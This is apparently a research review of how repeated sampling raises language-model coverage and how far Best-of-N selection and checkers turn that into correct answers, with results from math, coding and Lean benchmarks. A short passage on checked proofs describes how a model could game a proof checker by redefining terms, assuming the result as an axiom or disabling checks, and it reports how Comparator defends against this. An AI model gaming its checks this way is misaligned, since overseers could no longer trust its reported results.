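# How often language models can produce good answers when sampled repeatedly, and how far Best-of-N selection turns this into better answers

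## What coverage and Best-of-N mean

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt many times and collecting its answers. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of those answers is correct. Best-of-N is a common way to choose a single answer from the many. A scorer, usually another model, rates all N answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. Both belong to research on inference-time computation, which is the computing power used when a model answers rather than during training.

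A model that solves a mathematics problem about once in 100 attempts can, in one sense, solve it. How useful this is depends on how many attempts someone can run and whether anyone can tell the good answer from the bad ones.

### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy search always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same answer. Sampling draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Since later probabilities depend on earlier tokens, a solution that starts with an equation may continue differently from one that starts with a guess. The probability of a whole answer is the product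 of the probabilities of its tokens.

A setting called temperature controls how much sampled answers vary. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it out. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem and 0.8 when it had 100. Variety helps with 100 attempts because only one of them has to work. So the chance that a sampled answer is correct (the single-attempt success rate, or p from here on) depends on the model, the problem and the sampling settings.

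The theoretical literature describes sampling from a model as drawing from a probability distribution over complete answers to a prompt, called the base policy. The word "base" is slightly misleading because the term covers models that have had post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, as well as models trained only on next-token prediction.

### Best-of-N, step by step

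Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the procedure as a three-line algorithm:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt from the base policy, each independently of the others.
2. Run a reward model on every answer to get a score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The reward model is trained to approximate what one actually wants, such as agreement with human preference or a proof that a proof checker accepts. Huang and colleagues call this the true reward, and in their setting the person running the procedure can't observe it. In other settings, a program that checks a formal proof or compares a final answer with the known one serves as an exact checker, so the score and the true reward are the same. "Verifier" covers both exact checkers and reward models, however unreliable.

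A gain from Best-of-N needs two things to go right. A good answer has to be among the N samples, and the scorer has to pick it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call these coverage and precision. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, make much the same cut when they separate the distribution that proposes answers from the verifier that chooses among them. For a problem with right and wrong answers, the chance that Best-of-N returns a right one is a product:

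P(right answer returned) = P(at least one of N is right) × P(scorer picks a right one, given that there is one)

Old results on Codex show how much the two factors can differ. Chen and colleagues tested a version with extra fine-tuning on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of 100 samples solved 77.5%. When the researchers picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. An exact checker would have gained about 40 percentage points over a single sample, while this scorer gained fewer than 7. Choosing by total instead of average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. More sampling raises the first factor, coverage, but doesn't by itself improve the second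 and may well reduce it, since there are more wrong answers that the scorer could rank highest.

### The claim and the studies behind it

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee good results when the base policy has poor coverage and the reward model is imperfect. However, they say that standard language models can show "favorable coverage over desirable responses in standard tasks of interest", and that this coverage improves performance at inference time, citing Brown and colleagues, Snell and colleagues, and *Inference Scaling Laws* by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024).

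The sentence makes a modest claim, since "can" means only that such cases exist. It is also vague, because Huang and colleagues don't quantify "favorable". Readers have to look in the three cited studies for what "standard" and "desirable" mean.

The "standard" models in these studies range from raw pre-trained models to models fine-tuned for the task they were tested on. Brown and colleagues sampled from openly available Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Some of these were plain next-token predictors and others were instruction-tuned. They also used one instruction-tuned coding model from DeepSeek. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise wrong answers or to judge the steps of a solution, because they found that off-the-shelf models could not do either well on their test problems. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia,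 Mistral and the mathematics model Llemma.

In all three studies, "desirable" means only that an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Snell and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. Wu and colleagues used MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Brown and colleagues used both and added formal proofs, competitive programming and repairs to real software repositories. On the word problems, they counted a sample as correct if its final answer matched the reference, so a solution with faulty reasoning could also pass. None of the three studies scored answers for being helpful, honest or harmless. The cited evidence therefore doesn't cover "desirable responses" in the ordinary sense, or in the sense suggested by "alignment" in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper.

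The theorem uses Huang and colleagues' definition of coverage, which is a ratio of probabilities, while the cited experiments report how many problems a model solved. The two can be related with a little algebra.

### pass@k and how to estimate it

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues credit it to earlier work on translating pseudocode into programs. For one problem with single-attempt success rate p, the formula is short. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

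P(at least one of k attempts is correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, however, and measuring pass@k directly by drawing k samples and checking whether any passes is noisy. Chen and colleagues' remedy was to draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

estimate of pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples, taken from the n, that contain no correct answer. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. Any particular group of k independent samples is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction averages over every such group, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, and the expected value of the estimator is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over the possible values of c.

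A more obvious method is to estimate p as c/n and put that into the formula, but the result is too low on average. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so noise in the estimate of p raises the average failure probability. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100. With n = 200, a problem with p = 0.01 has a 63.4% true chance of success in 100 attempts, but the estimate averages about 55% over repetitions of the experiment. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a team that draws more samples can appear to have a better model.

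The formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using n for the number of test cases run on a single program. The formula can still be calculated, but the result has nothing to do with repeated attempts. For agents that edit files over many turns, one sample has to be one complete run from a fresh start.

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the individual pass@k values, which is not the same as applying the formula to the average success rate. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. After ten attempts, the chances of success are about 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. Putting the average success rate of 36% into the formula would give 99%. That figure is too high because extra attempts soon stop helping on the easy problem, and ten attempts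 still rarely solve the hardest one.

### The coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the base policy with some better policy that one would like to match. Write b(y) for the probability that the base policy gives answer y to a prompt, and q(y) for the probability under the better policy. The coverage coefficient is the average of q(y)/b(y) over answers drawn from the better policy:

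coverage coefficient = Σ q(y) × q(y)/b(y)

The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the better policy relies more on answers the base policy rarely produces. Lower values are better. If the better policy ever gives an answer that the base policy cannot produce, the coefficient is infinite.

Now suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and let the better policy be the base policy restricted to its correct answers. One could imagine sampling from the model and silently throwing away every mistake. The correct answers have total probability p under the base policy, so restricting to them means dividing each one's probability by p. For every correct answer q(y) = b(y)/p, and for every wrong one q(y) = 0. The ratio q(y)/b(y) is then 1/p for each answer that the better policy can give, and the average of a constant is that constant:

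coverage coefficient = 1/p

No other policy that is always right has a lower coefficient, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that any distribution confined to the correct answers has a coefficient of at least 1/p. This bound is also the average number of attempts needed to get the first correct answer.

With p = 0.01 the coefficient is 100, but the chance that 100 attempts all fail is still 0.99^100, or about 37%. Getting that down to 5% takes about 298 attempts. For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts, three times the coefficient. The table applies this to the three Codex problems, the worked example and one much harder case.

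| Single-attempt success rate p | Coverage coefficient 1/p | Attempts for roughly a 95% chance or better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 298 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 598 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A success rate measured on a right-or-wrong task can be converted directly into a coverage coefficient, which connects the experiments to the theorem. The cited studies are therefore relevant to the claim, but only for the tasks they tested.

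This connection is weaker when quality comes in degrees. Suppose the base policy gives a decent answer 10% of the time, an excellent one 0.1% of the time, and a useless one otherwise, while the better policy gives the decent answer 90% of the time and the excellent one 10%. The ratios are 9 and 100. Their average under the better policy is 18.1, but the largest ratio, which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage, is 100. In the right-or-wrong case above, the two numbers agree because the ratio is constant. Huang and colleagues suggest this agreement is the likely reason Best-of-N did respectably in their experiments, and they expect the numbers to differ under finer standards, such as judging a whole proof and not just its last line. Chat answers look more like the graded case because they can be a bit better or worse in many ways at once, so a single p does not describe them.

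*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, builds the sampling budget into the definition. Its coverage profile at N is the probability that an answer drawn from the better policy has a ratio of N or more, so a low value is again good. For right-or-wrong problems and the restricted policy, this is the share of problems with p no greater than 1/N, where N attempts can't be relied on to produce a correct answer. The paper proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work, assuming the scorer is the task's exact reward. The proof therefore addresses the first factor in the product above and takes the second for granted.

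### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

Language models normally give every token some probability, however tiny, so every possible answer has some probability too. As Brown and colleagues note, any such model therefore reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. This doesn't show that the model is useful, since a monkey hitting 27 keys at random would also reach perfect coverage, even though its chance of typing a given 50-character answer is about 1 in 10^72 per attempt.

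(In practice even the limit can fail. Chen and colleagues sampled Codex with a method that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. An answer that needs one of those tokens has probability zero, and no amount of sampling will produce it.)

So "favorable coverage" has to mean that 1/p is comfortably below the number of samples someone can pay for. Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on most tasks, but stopped at 250 on software repairs to limit the cost. Ten thousand attempts give a 95% chance of solving a problem if p = 0.0003, but only a 1% chance if p is one in a million. After 10,000 failures on a problem, such as the Pythia models had on competitive programming, we cannot tell whether the success rate is one in a million or as low as that of a monkey typing at random.

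A low p also makes it harder to select a right answer. If one answer in 10,000 is right and a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one.

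## Repeated sampling scored by an exact checker

The simplest way to find out whether a model's many attempts include a correct answer is to check them all with a program. Brown and colleagues did this on five tasks.

| Task | Problems | Attempts at each | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the answer key |
| MATH, competition problems | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the answer key |
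| MiniF2F-MATH, competition problems restated in Lean | 130 | 10,000 | Lean accepts the proof |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 140 | 10,000 | The program gives the expected output on every test |
| SWE-bench Lite, issues from real software projects | 300 | 250 | The project's unit tests pass |

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its software checks every step. Someone who wants a Lean proof can run that software on each sample and keep one that passes. Coverage on GSM8K and MATH is measured with an answer key, which only someone who already knows the answers has. That coverage is therefore an upper limit on what a user could get out of the samples.

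### Coverage after 250 or 10,000 attempts

Brown and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the first four tasks. SWE-bench Lite needs longer prompts than these models could take, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct there with Moatless Tools, a framework that lets a model search and edit a code repository over many turns.

The DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with one attempt. GPT-4o beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts all three of them overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, or 126 of the 128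 problems.

Repeated sampling also helped weaker models, though not on every task. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems per attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts, or ten problems out of 140. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and no instruction tuning, went from 0.27% per attempt to 57% within 10,000 attempts on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Yet none of the eight Pythia models, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. That may be right, but it doesn't explain how a model as small as Pythia-160M could "solve" more than half of the MATH problems.

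### What the extra attempts cost

Many attempts from a cheap model can cost less than one attempt from an expensive model. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 API prices, using Moatless Tools with each. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation, which multiplies their price of $0.0072 per DeepSeek attempt by 250 attempts and 300 issues.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
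|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | about $540 |

Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved more issues than one attempt from either of the other models, at less than a third of the cost. But DeepSeek's 56% result cost about ten times as much as Claude's single attempt per issue. The table has no result for Claude with ten attempts per issue, so we can't compare the two models at a budget of about $540.

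It also leaves out the work of choosing a patch. The five DeepSeek attempts count as a success if any of them passes the tests, and those tests come from the project developers' eventual fix for the issue. A developer with a new bug report has no such tests. She would have five patches, some of them wrong, and would need to write tests or read the code to decide which to keep.

The researchers also compared the two Llama models by computation. Each token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly nine times as much arithmetic as one from the 8-billion-parameter model, so the small model can make about nine attempts with the computation the large one uses for a single attempt. With equal total computation, the small model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the large model nearly always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

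### Ability or lucky guesses

Since the checker for GSM8K and MATH ignores the reasoning, 10,000 attempts leave a lot of room for lucky accidents.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's reasoning chains on GSM8K whose answers had been marked correct. They graded three chains per problem and grouped the problems by single-attempt success rate.

| Single-attempt success rate | Chains graded | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
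|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 chains, 96 were sound, so even on problems the model rarely solved, it mostly succeeded by reasoning properly. The three chains in the last column belong to a horse-racing problem whose answer key gives an average loss of $3 instead of $3.50 because of an arithmetic error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was marked correct for answering $3, while the 70-billion-parameter model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts and so missed full coverage on GSM8K.

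The audit is reassuring about a competent model on easy problems, but it included no reasoning chains from the Pythia or Gemma models on MATH, where the jump in coverage is much harder to believe.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested those results by comparing the samples that Brown and colleagues had released for the 128 MATH problems with a method that uses no model. The method lists the answers in the MATH training set from most to least common and submits the same list for every problem. With k guesses, it counts as solving a problem if the right answer is among the first k on the list.

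A thousand such guesses cover 73% of the problems. Every Pythia model did worse than the list, including Pythia-160M, which covered 57% with 10,000 samples. Yona and colleagues read ten chains with correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that did worse than the list, and found wrong reasoning in nine. One went from 10 = 4x to x = 5 and so reached the correct answer.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The 1,000 answers on the list are all different, whereas 1,000 samples contain many repeats, as Yona and colleagues point out. Some of Pythia's deficit may come from this repetition. The list also draws on knowledge of which answers the makers of MATH tend to use. Even so, a coverage score on MATH that anyone can beat without reading the question can't be good evidence of mathematical ability.

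For stronger models the picture is more mixed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples. To see how far this beats guessing, Yona and colleagues use a normalized score:

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage)

Here that is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89, so the model solved about 89% of what the list missed. Then they tried ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list, which covered 91%. They conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing, and that most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first few attempts.

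I think the numbers support a weaker conclusion. The gap between 91% and 97% is about eight problems, which the model needed more than ten samples to answer correctly and whose answers the list didn't contain. Even when the list contains the right answer to a problem, the model may not have guessed it. Llama might have needed 50 attempts to work out an answer that also happens to be common. The final answer is the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the chains from hard MATH problems to tell them apart.

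Guessing did even better on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions. Yona and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini models on 128 of these questions and listed the most common answers to each type of question. With enough guesses, the list beat the models, and the mixture beat both. Some types of question have few possible answers, and these were very hard for the models.

Researchers have since tried several ways to stop correct guesses from counting toward coverage. The most ambitious is CoT-Pass@K, a measure from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

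That 2025 paper uses the usual pass@k estimator, but counts a sample as correct only if the answer is right and another language model judges the reasoning to be right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions, with separate edits to the reasoning and to the final answer. The verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The judges didn't reliably notice the errors planted in the reasoning, and the measure's original judge also passed most of the wrong answers.

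Other researchers limit the opportunity to guess. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the correct answer by luck. However, a problem with a true success rate of 1% has only a 28% chance of yielding a correct answer in 32 attempts, so a low cap hides many of the rare successes that repeated sampling is meant to reveal.

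A better solution is to use tasks where guessing rarely works, such as writing programs or proofs, since a common program or proof is very unlikely to fit a new problem. The ten CodeContests problems that Gemma-2B solved are therefore more convincing than the 73 MATH problems that Pythia-160M solved, provided the tests are sound.

### Mistakes in the tests

A test suite can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones. More sampling can make up for the first error, but it makes the second more likely to occur. If a suite rejects half of all correct programs at random, the success rate per attempt halves, and about twice as many attempts make up for it. But if a suite accepts a wrong program in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one false pass after 250 attempts is 92%, even if the model can't solve the problem.

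Brown and colleagues found faults in both of their coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%) had flaky tests, which pass and fail the same code on different runs. For 30 of the 34, even the official solution sometimes failed. Some tests were flaky because Python sets have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort its output passes only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. They ran the tests for these problems 11 times and took the majority result. They found the same trend when they left the 34 problems out, so flaky tests don't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

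The CodeContests tests sometimes reject correct programs. Of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, extra test inputs that were generated automatically break the rules of the problem, such as a zero where the description requires a positive number. More attempts make it more likely that a model will write a correct program that also happens to match the expected output, so part of the improvement from repeated sampling isn't an improvement in programming.

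Errors of this kind can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had already screened for bad tests in 2024. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the benchmark.

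In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. On either kind of problem, a model could fix the described bug in thousands of samples without any of them passing the tests.

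When models did pass these tests on SWE-bench Verified, they may have relied on memory as well as skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning that, according to the software's release notes, a later version had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce official fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. The best score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

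OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Engineers reported this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review flagged it in 4.1%. For repeated sampling, this fault is more dangerous than the others because each further attempt is another chance to produce an incomplete fix that passes.

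### Newer models on harder problems

Models released since 2024 solve many of those problems on the first attempt. Testing whether repeated sampling still helps therefore requires problems that these newer models usually fail.

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports such a test on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing scores about zero. Epoch ran GPT-5 on 290 problems, 32 times each. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average. Counting a problem as solved if any run solved it, four runs solved 39% and 32 runs solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

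Epoch AI then chose ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% no matter how many times it was run, but noted that these experiments can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one. For example, if a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, its success rate is about one in 1,000. If all ten problems were like this, GPT-5 would still have about a 28% chance of failing all 1,320 attempts at them.

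A better model can improve results far more than extra attempts do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved 13% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and together solved 17%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claimed 98% for its new model. The setups differed and the 98% is OpenAI's own figure, but the gap is much too large for a few more runs of GPT-5 Pro to close.

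Unsolved problems are an even harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. All 68 were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

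Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or different setups, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
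|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Epoch AI doesn't count the later solutions in Astra's official score, which remains 3%, because budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied. For the same reason, the results don't form a proper pass@k curve.

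Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repetition added nothing to coverage there. It also solved problems 548 and 571, but a single attempt at either would probably have failed. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also made 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. It made between two and five attempts at each, which is very few by the standards of 2024. If Astra's success rate on a problem is one in three, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time, so some of the 56 may be no harder for Astra than problem 548.

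A single attempt can also now include much of the trial and error that used to take place across separate samples. Brown and colleagues limited a Lean proof to 200 tokens and gave the model no chance to correct it. An attempt at an Erdős problem can last for days, while the model writes code, searches an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and tests proofs in its own copy of Lean.

### What a checked proof establishes

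A model that makes many attempts, or one very long one, has many chances to exploit a flaw in the checker. With Lean alone, a submission might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. It compares the submitted statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch on a separate system. Users must still trust Comparator, its isolated environment and Lean's small core program, but the guarantee is far stronger than the one unit tests give.

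The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ slightly from the question mathematicians had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but settled only four of those problems beyond dispute. One statement used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remained open. For the new benchmark, Bloom chose or reviewed the statements.

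A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before writing it in Lean. Epoch AI notes that when an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code went into proving a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. The 3% score therefore measures how often Astra both found a proof and formalized it within $300, and Astra may find correct proofs more often than that.

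A checker also doesn't show how many attempts came before the one that passed. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with complete Lean proofs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success, but didn't disclose how many or what the failures cost. Even if every published proof is correct, we can't work out the success rate from them. Measuring it requires fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every failure, as Epoch did.

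Even then, a failure shows only that one model did not find a solution within one budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least 12 of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's attempts were therefore solved within two months.

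## How coverage grows with the number of samples

If coverage followed a known curve, someone who has drawn 100 answers to each problem could easily estimate the coverage from 10,000 before paying for them. Brown and colleagues found a formula that fits many of their results. Other researchers have since explained where the formula comes from and tested how well such curves can be predicted.

### The exponentiated power law

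Brown and colleagues took their formula from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which used it to relate success on coding problems to the computing power spent on training. They put the number of samples, k, in place of training compute:

log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

Taking the exponential of both sides gives coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b), which is why this is called an "exponentiated power law". The constant a is negative because coverage is below 1, which makes its logarithm negative. The constant b is negative because more samples bring coverage closer to 1 and its logarithm closer to 0, so k^b must shrink as k grows. With one sample the formula reduces to exp(a), so a reflects how well the model does on a single attempt, and b sets how quickly further attempts help.

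With k on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives an S-shaped curve with a long, nearly straight middle, where each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly the same number of percentage points to coverage.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted the formula to Brown and colleagues' results for seven Pythia models on MATH. They write it as −log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b), which makes both constants positive. For Pythia-160M they get a = 6.591 and b = 0.280. These values give a coverage of 0.14% with one sample, about half the measured 0.27%, and 61% with 10,000 samples, close to the measured 57%.

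Brown and colleagues note that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proof benchmark MiniF2F-MATH doesn't follow the formula closely. The formula also can't describe the Pythia models on CodeContests, because their coverage was zero and zero has no logarithm.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have similar curves. When they slid the curves sideways to line them up at the same starting coverage, the curves nearly overlapped. This would mean that a weak model and a strong one must multiply the number of samples by about the same factor to get from, say, 10% to 25% coverage, although the weak one needs more samples to reach 10%.

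In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for Pythia, b rises steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter one. If the curves overlapped exactly when shifted sideways, every model in the family would have the same b, because the shift changes only a. According to these fits, Pythia-70M needs about 14 times as many samples to reach 25% coverage as to reach 10% (roughly 8,500 rather than 620), while Pythia-12B needs about four times as many (19 rather than 5). The curves are therefore only loosely similar in shape, at least for Pythia on MATH, where many of the correct answers seem to have been lucky guesses.

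### Why a set of problems behaves differently from one problem

The formula is puzzling because no single problem follows it. The failure rate on one problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. If p = 0.01, every 69 additional attempts halve the chance of failure. A power law falls much more slowly. With b = 0.3, each halving of the failure rate requires a tenfold increase in attempts.

(The formula is about −log(coverage), not failure, but the two are almost equal once coverage is high. At 95% coverage, −log(coverage) is 0.051 and the failure rate is 0.05.)

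Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each of the 128 MATH problems separately. Every curve declined exponentially, as it must when attempts are independent, but the average over the problems followed a power law. The power law must therefore come from averaging over problems with different success rates.

Write f(p) for the density of success rates across the problems, so that f is high where many problems have similar values of p. Then

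average failure after k attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

After 1,000 attempts, a model has only a 0.004% chance of still failing a problem it solves with probability p = 0.01 per attempt, but a 90% chance of still failing one with p = 0.0001. So nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with p around 1/1,000 or lower. In general, the failure rate after k attempts is close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. As k grows, the failure rate therefore falls only about as fast as that share shrinks.

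Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into two theorems. The first says that a power law in the density near zero is enough to produce a power law in coverage. Suppose that for all p below some small value,

f(p) = C × p^(b−1) + an error of order p^(b−1+θ)

where b, C and θ are positive. Then for large k,

−log(coverage) ~ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The result follows because (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, and integrating C × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) over p gives C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

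The second theorem goes the other way. If −log(coverage) ~ A × k^(−b) for large k, then under mild regularity assumptions

f(p) ~ (A / Γ(b)) × p^(b−1) as p approaches 0

So if coverage follows a power law, the success rates must be spread in this way near zero, and b describes how common very hard problems are. When b = 1, the density is flat near zero, but when b is below 1, it grows without limit as p approaches zero. All seven Pythia fits have b below 0.4, so the problems are heavily concentrated at the hard end.

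### Two examples

Suppose first that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then f(p) = 1, and the average failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Coverage is therefore 1 − 1/(k + 1), and each tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures about tenfold.

Now suppose success rates follow a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.3 × p^(−0.7). This set has many more hard problems. The average success rate is still 23%, but a quarter of the problems have p below 0.01. The exact failure rate is Γ(1.3) × Γ(k + 1) / Γ(k + 1.3), which is close to 0.90 × k^(−0.3) for large k. The last column of the table shows a set with the same average in which every problem has p = 0.23.

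| Attempts | Failure, even spread | Failure, Beta(0.3, 1) | Failure, every p = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
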